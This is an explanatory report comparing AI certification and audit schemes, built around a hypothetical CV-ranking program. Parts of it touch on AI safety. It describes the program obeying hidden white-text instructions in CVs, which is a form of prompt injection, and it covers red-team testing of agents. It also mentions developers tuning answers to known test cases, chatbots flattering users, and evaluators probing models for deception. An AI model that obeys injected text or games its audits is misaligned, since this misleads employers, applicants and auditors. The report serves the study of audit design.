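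The department replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. This is weak evidence of compliance, because the department had hardly looked for violations. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising to handle complaints better, monitor the yearly audits and ask employers to demonstrate their tools. But it declined to investigate why complaints were so rare or to create a process for finding violations without them. Timko and Schmidt expect stronger enforcement, which would benefit their firm, DCI Consulting, because it sells these bias audits.

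### Enforcement in 2026

Sam Levine, who formerly led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has since become the department's commissioner. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reported in November that he had brought a more aggressive approach in his first ten months. The city has increased the department's budget and staff, and a new Research and Analytics Division can support complex investigations. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools, although the department's priorities also include personalised pricing, hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

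More investigators could help the department check claims that outsiders cannot. If an employer says its managers give an interview more weight than a program's ranking, the department could ask for 200 past decisions and check how often a low-ranked applicant got the job. It still could not penalise an employer whose tool really is outside the definition. Fisher Phillips describes bills in the state legislature that would close this gap and let applicants sue the developers and vendors that supply the tools, as well as the employers that use them.

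## How the criteria and the evidence differ: one hiring tool under every scheme

New York's law applies only to tools for hiring and promotion, but a hiring tool could go through any of the seven schemes. Suppose a Danish company sells a program that scores job applicants from 0 to 100 based on their CVs, ranks them and emails interview invitations to the highest-ranked. The program runs on a language model that the company rents from a large developer and has trained further on its clients' past hiring decisions. Employers in Copenhagen and New York use it.

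The program has two faults that the company hasn't noticed. It takes 15 points off any CV with a gap of more than a year, because the recruiters whose decisions it learned from used to reject such applicants. It also follows instructions hidden in a CV, so an applicant can reach the top of the list by adding a request for full marks in white text on a white background.

### What each assessment would find

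For the D-Seal, the secretariat would assess the company from its self-evaluation, including its description of how it checks its data and models, but nobody would run the program. The company could get the seal with a sensible account of how it tests for bias by sex and ethnicity, even if the program still had both faults.

An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would also examine the company, but in more depth, by reading its risk and impact assessments, sampling its records and interviewing managers. The auditor wouldn't have to run the program either. The auditor might discover the career-break penalty through unanswered complaints from parents returning to work, but there may be no such complaints.

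Under IEEE CertifAIEd, the assessor would examine the program itself, mainly by reading the company's Case for Ethics and its supporting documents. IEEE's *Ontological Specification for Ethical Algorithmic Bias* (2022) says it is necessary to directly consult the people affected, to avoid unjustified assumptions about what matters to them. Someone returning from parental leave, for example, might well ask how the program treats career breaks. If the company consulted only recruiters, the certifier could receive a thorough file that never mentioned career breaks.

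In the Responsible AI Institute's 2022 scheme, an auditor would ask the company the hiring questions and check its answers against documents. The company could submit results from outside testers, but could probably pass without any, so both faults could go unnoticed.

If the company first sells the program after 2 December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require the company to do its own assessment. It will check its own quality management and technical documentation, and will hand them over only if an authority asks. The company will also run the program to test it, but engineers who overlooked career breaks when building the program may overlook them again in testing.

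In New York, an employer would give its auditor data on past applicants, and the auditor could calculate the impact ratios without running the program. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 50 of the men and 200 of the women have career breaks. The program selects 20 per cent of the people without a break and 4 per cent of those with one. It therefore selects 192 men and 168 women, and the impact ratio for women is 0.88. This is above the four-fifths mark, although a career break cuts an applicant's chances to a fifth of what they would otherwise be.

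For AIUC-1, the company would supply evidence of its controls, and testers would run the program and attack it. They look for tricks like hidden text in a CV, so they would probably find that fault unless the company had limited the scope to the function that sends invitations. They would also test for biased output, but would find the career-break penalty only if they thought to submit two CVs that were identical except for a gap. Testing under BSI's scheme for language models might also reveal the penalty, depending on the tasks BSI chose. None of the schemes' published criteria clearly require comparing two such CVs, although it would take minutes.

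| Scheme | Object | Source of criteria | Fixed, or chosen after a risk profile? | Main evidence | Technical testing | Validity | What triggers reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE CertifAIEd | One product | IEEE's expert groups | Chosen after an ethical risk profile | Case for Ethics and supporting documents | Not required of the assessor | None stated | A new setting, for the maker's own tests |
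| D-Seal | A company | The scheme's owner and its advisers | Depends on the company's profile | Self-evaluation that the secretariat checks | None by outsiders | Subject to yearly checks | The yearly check |
| Responsible AI Institute (2022) | One system in one use | The institute | Questions adapted to the use and its risks | Scored answers and documents | Outside tests earn points | One year | The yearly reassessment |
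| ISO/IEC 42001 | An AI management system | ISO and IEC | Fixed requirements, but controls chosen after a risk assessment | Documents, records, interviews and observation | Not required of the auditor | Three years | Yearly surveillance, complaints and renewal |
| AIUC-1 | One AI agent | AIUC | Largely fixed, with optional controls | Evidence of controls and results of attacks | By outsiders, at least quarterly | One year | Quarterly tests and yearly recertification |
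| EU AI Act, internal control | One high-risk system | EU law and standards | Fixed, but often general | The maker's own documentation | By the maker | No certificate | A substantial modification |
| New York City | One tool's results | City law and rules | Fixed | Data on applicants, or test data | Not required of the auditor | One year | Continued use after a year |

### Why two accurate certificates can disagree

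Two auditors can reach opposite conclusions about the program without either making a mistake. Suppose an employer uses it to hire lift engineers, and 200 men and 200 women apply. The job requires a licence, which 100 of the men and 50 of the women hold. The program shortlists 80 of the licensed men, 40 of the licensed women and nobody else.

An auditor in New York would compare selection rates of 40 and 20 per cent and publish an impact ratio of 0.50, which suggests a serious disparity. Another auditor might measure the share of qualified people the program misses, and would find that it is 20 per cent in each group, which suggests no disparity. IEEE acknowledges in its specification that designers have to balance ethical requirements against one another, and gives accuracy and false-positive rates as an example.

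The auditors may also have examined different things. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sets out a plan from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) for audits of leading AI developers. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion about the whole that someone draws from a finding about a part. The four causes it describes could all affect the hiring company:

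- **The choice of version.** The company submits its standard program, while a special version for one large client has learned from that client's biased records.
- **Changed settings.** The auditor tests the program with one set of instructions to the language model, and the company rewrites them a month later.
- **Parts that fail together.** The model ranks foreign and Danish diplomas fairly, but the software that extracts text from CVs drops the foreign ones.
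- **A different security boundary.** The company protects the page where applicants upload their CVs, but leaves the storage behind it exposed.

In each case a favourable certificate could be accurate about what the auditor examined. A buyer with two conflicting results should therefore compare the version, settings, applicants and measure used in each audit before concluding that one auditor was careless.

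### Turning "fair" into a target

Some of these disagreements arise because a criterion such as "treat applicants fairly" leaves the measure open. Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, describe a way to settle it before testing begins. Their assessment catalogue, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, covers fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For fairness, the hiring company would work through these steps:

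1. **Rate the possible harm.** The catalogue gives a high rating to systems that have wide-ranging effects on personal rights, such as those that decide university admissions. The hiring program would probably get the same rating.
2. **Identify who could lose out.** The company starts with the groups in German equal-treatment law, which include people of a particular sex, age or ethnic origin and people with disabilities. It must also add any group at risk in this particular use, which is where people with career breaks should appear.
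3. **Decide what fair treatment means.** The company might conclude that the program may favour applicants with a required licence but may not penalise a gap.
4. **Choose a measure and a target.** The catalogue lists 19 definitions of fairness. The company could compare the share of qualified applicants shortlisted from each group, and allow a difference of up to five percentage points. It must justify both the measure and the limit.
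5. **Test and monitor.** The company tests the model on data it did not learn from, then tests the whole program, including the software around the model. It also plans how to monitor the results in use.
6. **Argue from the results.** The company explains whether it met its targets, records any shortfall and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

Suppose the test data contain 300 qualified applicants without a career break and 100 with one. The program shortlists 240 of the first group (80 per cent) and 56 of the second (56 per cent). The difference is 24 percentage points, far above the limit of five. Anyone who reads the file can see it.

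The catalogue sets no thresholds, because a limit that suits one application could be too lax or too strict for another. A company could therefore allow itself a difference of 30 points, and missing a target does not automatically mean failing the assessment. This is close to the main weakness of ISO/IEC 42001. But the company would have to defend the 30 points in writing for this program, and an assessor could reject the defence. The assessor may also run independent tests instead of relying on the company's, which gives more assurance, as Poretschkin and colleagues point out.

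Bad data can make results misleading even when the target is precise. If the company uses its clients' old decisions to label which applicants in the test were qualified, it will count many people with career breaks as unqualified. The 24-point difference could then disappear from the results even though the program treated people the same as before. An assessor would have to check how the company labelled the data as well as the final figure.

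*Evaluation methods and frameworks* (Scher, Kopeinik and colleagues, 2024) compares Fraunhofer's framework with six others. One from the German association VDE grades a system from A to G, while the European Commission's self-assessment list consists of 135 yes-or-no questions. The paper found that some of the seven frameworks lacked the detail an auditor would need to assess every aspect they covered. It concluded that the frameworks would have to be used on many different AI systems to show whether their technical detail was adequate.

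### Access to the model and to its history

Even with a good target, an auditor can miss a fault that the available evidence doesn't reveal. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish several kinds of access:

- With **black-box** access, the auditor can submit inputs and see the outputs.
- With **grey-box** access, the auditor also sees some of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words.
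- With **white-box** access, the auditor can examine the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and train it further.
- With **outside-the-box** access, the auditor sees material about how the developer built and uses the system, such as source code, training data and internal test results.

Their first argument against relying on black-box access is that an auditor can't submit every possible CV and has to guess which ones matter. A developer that knows the test cases can also correct the program's answers to those cases without fixing the underlying problem. Asking a language model to explain its decision helps little, because its explanation often doesn't match how it reached the result.

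With white-box access, an auditor can search more systematically for inputs that make the model fail by calculating how small changes to an input would affect the output. The auditor can also look for evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If nobody can tell from the model's internal activity whether a user is conservative or liberal, that is stronger evidence against this kind of flattery than sample conversations would be.

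This method would be less conclusive for the hiring program. A language model that reads a CV will probably represent the dates of each job internally, so an auditor could detect a career break there even if the program took no points off for it. The auditor would still need to compare scores to find out whether it did.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box access should be the minimum for an audit, because black-box tests provide concrete evidence about the particular system, work on any kind of model, and are easy for an auditor to repeat. This is compatible with the argument of Casper and colleagues, since black-box access can be necessary without being sufficient. The paper's argument is a more direct criticism of the schemes in which an auditor can approve a system without submitting any input to it.

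For the hiring program, outside-the-box access would probably add the most. An auditor who read the training data might notice that recruiters had rejected applicants with gaps in their CVs, and then submit pairs of CVs to see whether the program did the same. Access to the weights would add less, and the Danish company could not supply them anyway because it rents the model.

The model's developer may be reluctant to share them. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors run their analyses through a remote interface without copying the model, or work in a secure room at the developer's offices. Confidentiality contracts, which financial auditors already sign, would further reduce the risk of leaks. But the developer would have to agree to these measures, and Casper and colleagues expect developers to limit access unless the law requires them to grant it.

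### AVERI's assurance levels

AVERI's plan turns differences in access into a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A higher level means that an auditor can be more confident in the conclusion, whether it is good or bad for the company:

- **AAL-1, limited assurance:** Over a few weeks or months, auditors query several versions of a system, read some internal documents and interview key staff. They take much of what the company tells them on trust.
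- **AAL-2, moderate assurance:** Over several months or more, auditors see part of the system's inner workings and records of decisions and incidents. They repeat some of the company's tests and can detect carelessness, but could miss a long-running effort to hide something.
- **AAL-3, high assurance:** Over several years, auditors have full access to the models, monitor changes continuously and may examine any part of the company.
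- **AAL-4, very high assurance:** Auditors verify the company's claims continuously, on the assumption that it may be trying to deceive them. Their methods include unannounced inspections and checks on the computer hardware.

*Frontier AI Auditing* estimates that an AAL-1 audit costs roughly $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the top two levels several million dollars a year, but it calls these estimates very uncertain. It counts the evaluation group METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits. AVERI plans some pilots but does not mainly intend to carry out such audits itself. Its founder, Brundage, describes it in *The Launch of AVERI* as closer to a think tank.

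Leading developers may already be moving beyond AAL-1. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI, recommends giving outside evaluators the same access as a developer's own staff who do similar risk assessments. According to GovAI, chief executives of leading AI companies have committed to hosting evaluators with employee-like access, although most outside tests so far have used external interfaces.

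AVERI designed its levels for these developers, so they fit the hiring program only loosely. AIUC-1 is closest to AAL-1, because outsiders query the agent and auditors examine the controls around it. The tests recur every quarter, which is more than AAL-1 requires. However, AIUC's published requirements don't provide for the access to a model's inner workings that AAL-2 involves.

ISO/IEC 42001 is harder to place because its auditors interview staff and examine decision records, much as at AAL-2, but can finish without querying the system. That puts the technical part of the audit below AAL-1. CertifAIEd and the Responsible AI Institute's scheme fall below AAL-1 for the same reason, although individual assessors may do more than the rules require. The D-Seal is lower still because the secretariat works mainly from the company's own answers.

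A New York auditor has figures on real applicants, which AAL-1 doesn't guarantee, but doesn't need access to the program or interviews with the people who built it. The audit is therefore below AAL-1 overall, even though it is the only one of the seven that measures what happened to applicants.

Internal control under the EU's AI Act falls outside AVERI's scale because no outsider takes part. The Act's other route, for some biometric systems, could come close to AAL-2, since a notified body can examine the training data and run its own tests. As a last resort, the body can also access the model's parameters. AVERI reserves that kind of access for AAL-3, but that level also requires continuous monitoring.

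## Whether outsiders can check a certificate

The auditor of the Danish company's hiring program may see training data, test results and the program itself. An employer thinking of buying the program usually sees a logo or a one-page certificate. To decide how much to rely on the certificate, the employer needs to know whether it is real and current, what it covers, which criteria the auditor applied, what evidence the auditor saw, and whether anyone else could repeat the finding.

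For most schemes, the public record helps with the first three questions but hardly at all with the last two:

| Scheme | Real and current? | Scope | Criteria | Evidence | Repeatable by an outsider? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE CertifAIEd | IEEE's registry | Product and version, on Digicust's certificate | Top tier published | Report goes to the applicant | No |
| D-Seal | Public list | The company | Published, but vary by company | Answers go to the secretariat | No |
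| Responsible AI Institute (2022) | No public record of a full certificate | One system in one use | Eight of 89 questions published | Not published | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The certifier or IAF CertSearch | On the certificate | Standard on sale, choice of controls usually private | Not published | No |
| AIUC-1 | The holder or AIUC | On the certificate | Published | On request, in Cursor's case | Partly, by attacking the agent |
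| EU AI Act, internal control | EU database, once the rules apply | Intended purpose | Law public, standards on sale | Open to authorities | Only with the provider's test data |
| New York City | The employer's website | Tool and source of data | Public | Summary figures | Only the arithmetic |

### What the registers show

IEEE keeps one registry for certified products and another for products that have had only its lighter review. Its programme page links to the first but doesn't give a total, and the best-known certificates, Vienna's and Digicust's, became known through announcements. The assessors are easier to identify, because IEEE publishes the names, countries and levels of about 300 who are authorised. The auditor of Digicust's customs software is listed as a lead assessor. Buyers should look for a product in the registry itself, because in 2025 a separate IEEE site for digital credentials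 included CertifAIEd product entries marked "For demonstration".

The D-Seal's list shows whether a company holds the seal today, but it is less useful for judging how strict the scheme is. More than 50 companies were already going through certification at the launch in September 2021, according to Information Age's *Denmark launches seal of approval for tech*. Two years later the list had 36 names. Some of the early applicants may have failed, given up or let the seal lapse, but a list of current holders doesn't show which of these happened.

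Many certification bodies issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, so a buyer would need to know which one to ask. IAF CertSearch is a worldwide database of management-system certificates from accredited certification bodies. It can help a buyer spot a certificate from an unaccredited body, but it depends on the certification bodies to upload their records and keep them current. It does not cover product certificates such as CertifAIEd's.

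Some certification bodies offer their own search tools or customer lists. DNV's *Find a valid certificate* gives each certificate's standard and scope, and warns that a company may be missing for legitimate reasons, such as a first certification still in progress. TÜV NORD's *Customer list Trustworthy IT-Processes* includes only customers who agreed to appear. Absence from either list therefore proves little. A buyer who finds nothing can ask the certification body, because ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires it to confirm a certificate's validity and scope on request, except in special cases such as a security risk.

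The certification body's own accreditation status is also public. In the United States, ANAB publishes the dates of its suspensions of certification bodies and the reasons, sometimes only "Voluntary" or "Financial". Its separate list of withdrawals shows that Ernst & Young CertifyPoint's accreditation for management systems ended in February 2026, with the reason "Voluntary". A reader can't tell from that word what led to the decision, and a body on the list may still be accredited in another country.

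Buyers usually hear of an AIUC-1 certificate from the company that holds it. AIUC issues every certificate, so it can confirm whether one is still valid.

The EU's planned database will cover most of the uses in Annex III of the AI Act, including hiring. The Act requires a provider to enter the system's purpose, a short description of its data and logic, its declaration of conformity, any notified-body certificate and the instructions for use. These instructions must include the system's level of accuracy, so an applicant in Copenhagen should eventually be able to read the Danish company's own figures. The technical documentation behind those figures will stay private. Entries for police, migration and border-control systems will go into a section that only authorities can read, although the people those systems affect have some of the strongest reasons to check.

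A forged certificate is easier to detect than a poor audit. Each service that holds the Swiss label gets a certificate with a tamper-proof QR code, according to Swiss Digital Initiative's *Digital Trust Label*. Scanning the code can confirm that the certificate is genuine, but the audit behind it may still have been poor.

### Why reports stay confidential

Assessment reports would show outsiders the evidence behind a certificate, but certifiers seldom publish them. IEEE's certificate for Digicust refers to a report that went to "the submitter". ISO's rules require certification bodies to protect what they learn about a client. A SOC 2 report is restricted to certain readers, and companies usually show it to customers only under a confidentiality agreement.

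Some of this secrecy is justified. If AIUC's testers found that an agent paid a €500 refund after reading a certain sentence in a product review, publishing that sentence before the company fixed the fault would help thieves. Audit files can also contain source code, customers' personal data and candid remarks from employees, who might tell an auditor less if they expected their words to appear online. Accountants add that readers who do not understand the company's systems may misread a detailed report. They offer a short public version, SOC 3, which leaves out the individual tests and their results.

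These reasons don't apply to basic facts about the audit. A certifier could publish the version it examined, the dates, the number of tests, the failure rate and the parts of the system it left out without helping an attacker or exposing an employee. A buyer of the refund agent would learn much more from "3 failures in 2,000 attempts, all since corrected" than from a logo. Fewer tests tend to find fewer failures, so companies may fear that a competitor with a less thorough auditor would look better. This is a reason to publish the number of tests alongside the number of failures.

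New York shows that publication can work, at least for summary figures. Outsiders can check the auditor's arithmetic, and researchers have found weaknesses in some of the published audits. However, the posted summaries don't include the applicant data, and the city has no central register.

An outsider who uses a certified product can sometimes test it. For example, an employer with access to the hiring program could check it for the career-break penalty. This might show that the certifier's assessment had missed something, although it would not repeat that assessment. Applicants whom the program rejects normally don't have the access they would need to run such a check.

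### TRUSTe's privacy seals

Websites provide the best evidence of what can happen when a widely used seal is awarded after light checks. The American company TRUSTe awarded seals to websites that met its privacy requirements. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared sites with and without the seal among roughly half a million of the web's most popular sites.

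Edelman judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited them automatically. The software entered a new email address in each sign-up form and counted the messages that followed. It also installed downloads on virtual computers and looked for spyware. Edelman ran the same comparison for a rival seal from BBBOnLine, which belonged to the Better Business Bureau, an American organisation that handles complaints about companies.

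| Group | Sites | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

Sites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Edelman attributes this to adverse selection. A seal helps a dubious shop much more than it helps an honest shop with a good reputation, so if the certifier checks little, dubious shops will apply more often and mostly be approved.

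He derives a test from probability theory. A seal should raise a visitor's trust only if trustworthy sites are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. In his data, about 1.7 in every 1,000 trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 3.8 in every 1,000 untrustworthy ones. A visitor who knew these figures would have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

Edelman suggests that many visitors are slow to learn that a seal is unreliable, so a certifier can keep selling its seal for years on the reputation of its first clients. None of the 28 sites with TRUSTe's seal in January 1998 were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's measure, but 3.4 per cent of the 1,554 sites with it in January 2006 were. This trend is less certain than the main result, because he had to judge the earlier sites by their later behaviour.

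TRUSTe (2006) rejected an early version of the study, replying that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. It also argued that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy. Edelman, who disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, accepted that SiteAdvisor's tests did not match TRUSTe's rules, which did not limit how many emails a site could send.

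This is a fair objection to the word "untrustworthy", but it doesn't explain why sites with the seal did worse than sites without it. Edelman tested whether this was because they were more complex and had more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests. He compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, and those with TRUSTe's seal still did worse. Rejecting 12 per cent of applicants would not prevent the gap if the applicants were worse than average.

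The evidence for BBBOnLine's stricter seal is weaker than Edelman implies. Only three of its sites failed, and the seal holders' advantage over other sites was not statistically significant. Among the more complex sites, seal holders appeared to do worse, though that result was not significant either. The scheme required more evaluation than TRUSTe's, had a backlog of applicants, and later stopped accepting new ones.

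TRUSTe also failed to carry out checks it had promised. In November 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a settlement over its allegation that TRUSTe had skipped yearly recertifications of seal holders more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 but admitted no wrongdoing, and the FTC (2015) approved the final order the following March. TRUSTe's chief executive, Chris Babel, said the missed reviews concerned clients with multiyear contracts and that "the vast majority" of these clients had a review every other year (Los Angeles Times, *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers*, 2014).

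A visitor could not have noticed the missing reviews, because the seal looked the same whether or not TRUSTe had done that year's review. A public list of seal holders with the date of each one's last review would have made the gaps visible.

Edelman could do his study because TRUSTe published its list of members and SiteAdvisor could visit their websites without permission. But TRUSTe admitted that one of the four companies Edelman had singled out was on the list because of a database error and had never held a seal. Repeating the study for ISO/IEC 42001 would be hard because there is no reliable count of certificate holders, and testing their products would usually require a contract or the company's consent.

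### The allegations against Delve

In March 2026 an anonymous writer accused Delve, an American start-up, of helping to produce hundreds of compliance reports without genuine audits. Delve sells software that prepares companies for SOC 2 and other examinations. The reports concern data security, not AI performance, but many AI suppliers offer customers a SOC 2 report as evidence. A SOC 2 report is also half of the joint offering from the AICPA and AIUC.

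In *Delve*, DeepDelver (2026), who claimed to work for a former client, analysed leaked files that included 494 SOC 2 reports. DeepDelver found the same sentence about security software in 493 of them. All 259 Type 2 reports also had the same test procedures and conclusions. Each recorded that the auditor could not test certain controls because the events that trigger them had never happened. According to these reports, no client had changed key staff or lost a customer during the period.

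Even if 99 in 100 companies kept all their customers for three months, the chance that 259 independent companies all did so would be about 7 per cent. This calculation somewhat overstates the case because the leaked files included drafts and test entries, so they did not represent 259 separate companies. DeepDelver also alleged that the drafts contained the auditor's conclusions before the clients had described their systems, and that one client's final report differed from its draft only in the auditor's signature.

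Delve denied producing fake reports. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that Delve supplies software and draft templates, while independent licensed auditors test the controls and only they issue the final reports. It also says similar wording is normal because many companies adopt the same standard controls. The blog Development Corporate reported that Accorp, one of the audit firms DeepDelver named, denied any affiliation with Delve.

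Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, later conceded more in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, writing that the company had grown quickly and "fell short" of its own standard. He offered customers free new audits, removed some audit firms from Delve's network and halted automation that interacted with audits. But he also said the leak resulted from a targeted cyberattack, and called the posts a smear campaign that mixed fabricated claims with data taken out of context.

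The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, which Delve's co-founder described as "parting ways". In May, Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A* (2026) still referred to the matter as allegations.

Delve's explanation is more plausible for shared descriptions of controls than for shared results. Two companies may well use the same rule for deleting a departing customer's data, but an auditor has to check separately whether each company had a customer leave. The main dispute is whether the auditors did this, and the similarity of the drafts alone cannot settle it.

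A client who read only its own report would probably have noticed nothing odd. Someone found the repetition by comparing hundreds of reports, which confidentiality normally prevents. An accreditation body or professional regulator could search a certifier's reports for identical conclusions without publishing anything.

Individual readers have fewer options. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) advises Delve's customers to verify the auditor's accreditation and get written confirmation that the auditor designed and carried out its own tests. It also suggests that they compare the report's conclusions with how their own security actually works, which an outside buyer usually cannot do.

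### Running a test in secure hardware

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes reducing the need to trust the auditor by running tests inside a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner should be unable to read. Outsiders could then verify the result without seeing the model or the test data.

Suppose an auditor wants to test the hiring program with 1,000 pairs of CVs, where the two CVs in each pair are identical except for a career break in one. The auditor must keep the CVs secret, or the company could train its program to pass. The company also wants to keep its program secret.

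1. The auditor writes a short test script that scores both CVs in each pair and averages the difference. Both sides read it to make sure it cannot leak their secrets, then publish its "hash", a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the script.
2. An operator loads the script into the secure hardware. The processor calculates the script's hash and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built into the chip.
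3. The company and the auditor each check the signature and the hash. If both are correct, they send in the program and the CVs, encrypted so that only the secure hardware can read them.
4. The script runs all 2,000 CVs and finds an average penalty of 15 points. It outputs this figure with a hash of the program and a hash of the CVs, and the processor signs the whole statement.
5. An employer checks the signature using the manufacturer's public key. The employer now knows that a program with that hash lost 15 points on that test, without having to trust the company or the auditor about the figure.

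The employer still needs to know that the program it uses is the one the auditor tested, because the company could have one program tested and sell a different one. The company could also run its live service in secure hardware, so that the employer's computer receives a signed hash of the program and compares it with the hash in the audit.

Scoring 2,000 CVs costs little. The larger costs are suitable hardware, careful programming and keeping the live service in the secure environment. Every retraining changes the program's hash, so even a trivial update would require a new test. In this case, the developer that rents out the language model would also have to load it into the secure hardware. The developer might be more willing to do that than to give an auditor a copy.

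A poorly designed test can still produce a result with a valid signature. The hiring program penalises only gaps of more than a year, so if the auditor tested only gaps of six months, the hardware would sign an accurate result of zero. It would also sign an accurate result if the CVs came from an unrepresentative group of applicants.

The method also requires outsiders to trust the hardware's maker, as *Attestable Audits* acknowledges. One of the works it cites describes BadRAM, an attack in which someone with access to a computer makes a memory module misreport its size and can then tamper with protected data. Manufacturers can fix known weaknesses, but the company under audit should probably not host the machine.

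### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof, which doesn't rely on special hardware, lets one party prove that a statement is true without revealing the information that makes it true. Here the statement would be "the program with this fingerprint gives these scores to these CVs."

The company publishes the program's fingerprint, so it cannot later change the program unnoticed. The auditor hands over the CVs only after this. The company scores them and translates every addition and multiplication in the calculation into an equation. It then produces a proof that it knows numbers satisfying all the equations. To check the proof, the auditor tests combinations of the equations at random points, where a false calculation would almost certainly fail. Random masks hide the program's own numbers. Anyone can check the proof in much less time than it took to make.

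Making the proof is slow. In 2024, a system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a language model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, 2,000 CVs would take one machine 500 hours, or about three weeks. Proving is probably faster now, and several machines can share the work, but an ordinary test of the same size would take minutes or hours. The company also sees the CVs, so the auditor needs new ones for the next version.

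Either method could strengthen a scheme that tests products, such as AIUC-1, by establishing which version the testers examined and what they measured. Neither would help much with the organisational controls that an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor examines. For example, if the Danish company promises that a recruiter reads every application its program rejects, someone still has to observe the recruiters to check that they do.

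## Who hires and pays the auditor

Outsiders who cannot check a certificate have to trust the auditor, whom the assessed company usually chooses and pays. Suppose the Danish company asks several firms to bid for an audit of its hiring program. Most offer to read its documents and review its bias tests for sex and ethnicity. One also wants to submit its own CVs to the program, which would take longer and might find something embarrassing. The company has an obvious reason to choose one of the other firms, and the firm that offered the extra test may leave it out of its next bid. An audit can therefore miss a fault even when the auditor reports accurately, because the agreed scope leaves that fault out.

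The conflict grows if the auditor also sells advice. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. The danger of losing its business did not stop Andersen from approving Enron's accounts. The firm collapsed after the Enron fraud, and Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* cites the collapse as evidence that auditors risk their reputations. But an auditor's reputation suffers only if somebody discovers its mistakes, and most AI audit reports are confidential.

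Under ISO's rules, a body that certifies management systems may not sell advice on setting them up, and a person who has given a client such advice may not audit that client for two years. The client still chooses the certification body and pays its fees.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether payment changes what auditors report comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report the readings to the state regulator.

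The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 plants. They randomly chose 233 of them for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system changed several things together:

- The plant no longer chose its auditor. The researchers assigned one at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent technicians returned to a random sample of plants and measured the same pollutants again (a back-check).
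- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the back-checks.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates. Independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The plants then reduced their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest fall compared with the usual differences between plants. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so poor skills or equipment cannot fully explain their errors under the old one.

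The experiment can't fully separate the effects of its parts. Random assignment might have achieved little without the back-checks, or the back-checks might have worked nearly as well if plants had kept choosing their auditors. The results persuaded Gujarat's regulator to adopt random assignment in 2015.

### From chimneys to AI models

The method would be easiest to apply to audits like New York's, which produce figures that a second auditor can recalculate. The city could assign each employer an auditor at random, pay the auditor from a levy on all the employers, and have another team recalculate one audit in five from the original application records. An auditor who accepted a spreadsheet with rejected applicants missing would then run a real risk of being caught.

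This approach would be harder to apply to the most advanced AI models. A second technician can measure the same chimney against the same legal limit, but two competent evaluators looking for deceptive behaviour in a model may design different tests and honestly disagree. Their disagreement would then be weak evidence that either had done a bad job. Random assignment also works better with hundreds of plants and many auditors than with a handful of developers and the few organisations able to assess them.

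The regulator in Gujarat could also penalise or close plants. More truthful reports about an AI developer may change little if nobody can act on them.

### The PIP breast implants

Outside certification can also fail because the certifier looks at too little. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. Hundreds of thousands of women received PIP's implants before French inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified PIP's quality system. PIP had itself chosen and paid TÜV Rheinland, as EU law allowed.

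TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between November 1998 and March 2008 and announced every visit. In those years it never examined the company's business records or had the implants tested. PIP's staff hid the industrial silicone before inspections, and TÜV Rheinland said PIP had deceived it too. But PIP's invoices and delivery notes could have shown that the company was buying too little approved gel for the number of implants it made.

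The fee gave TÜV Rheinland little reason to do more than the rules required. A notified body that inspected unannounced while its competitors gave notice would probably have lost clients. The case doesn't prove that the fee made TÜV Rheinland lenient, since a determined fraudster can fool an honest auditor.

European courts then took years to decide what the certifier had owed the women:

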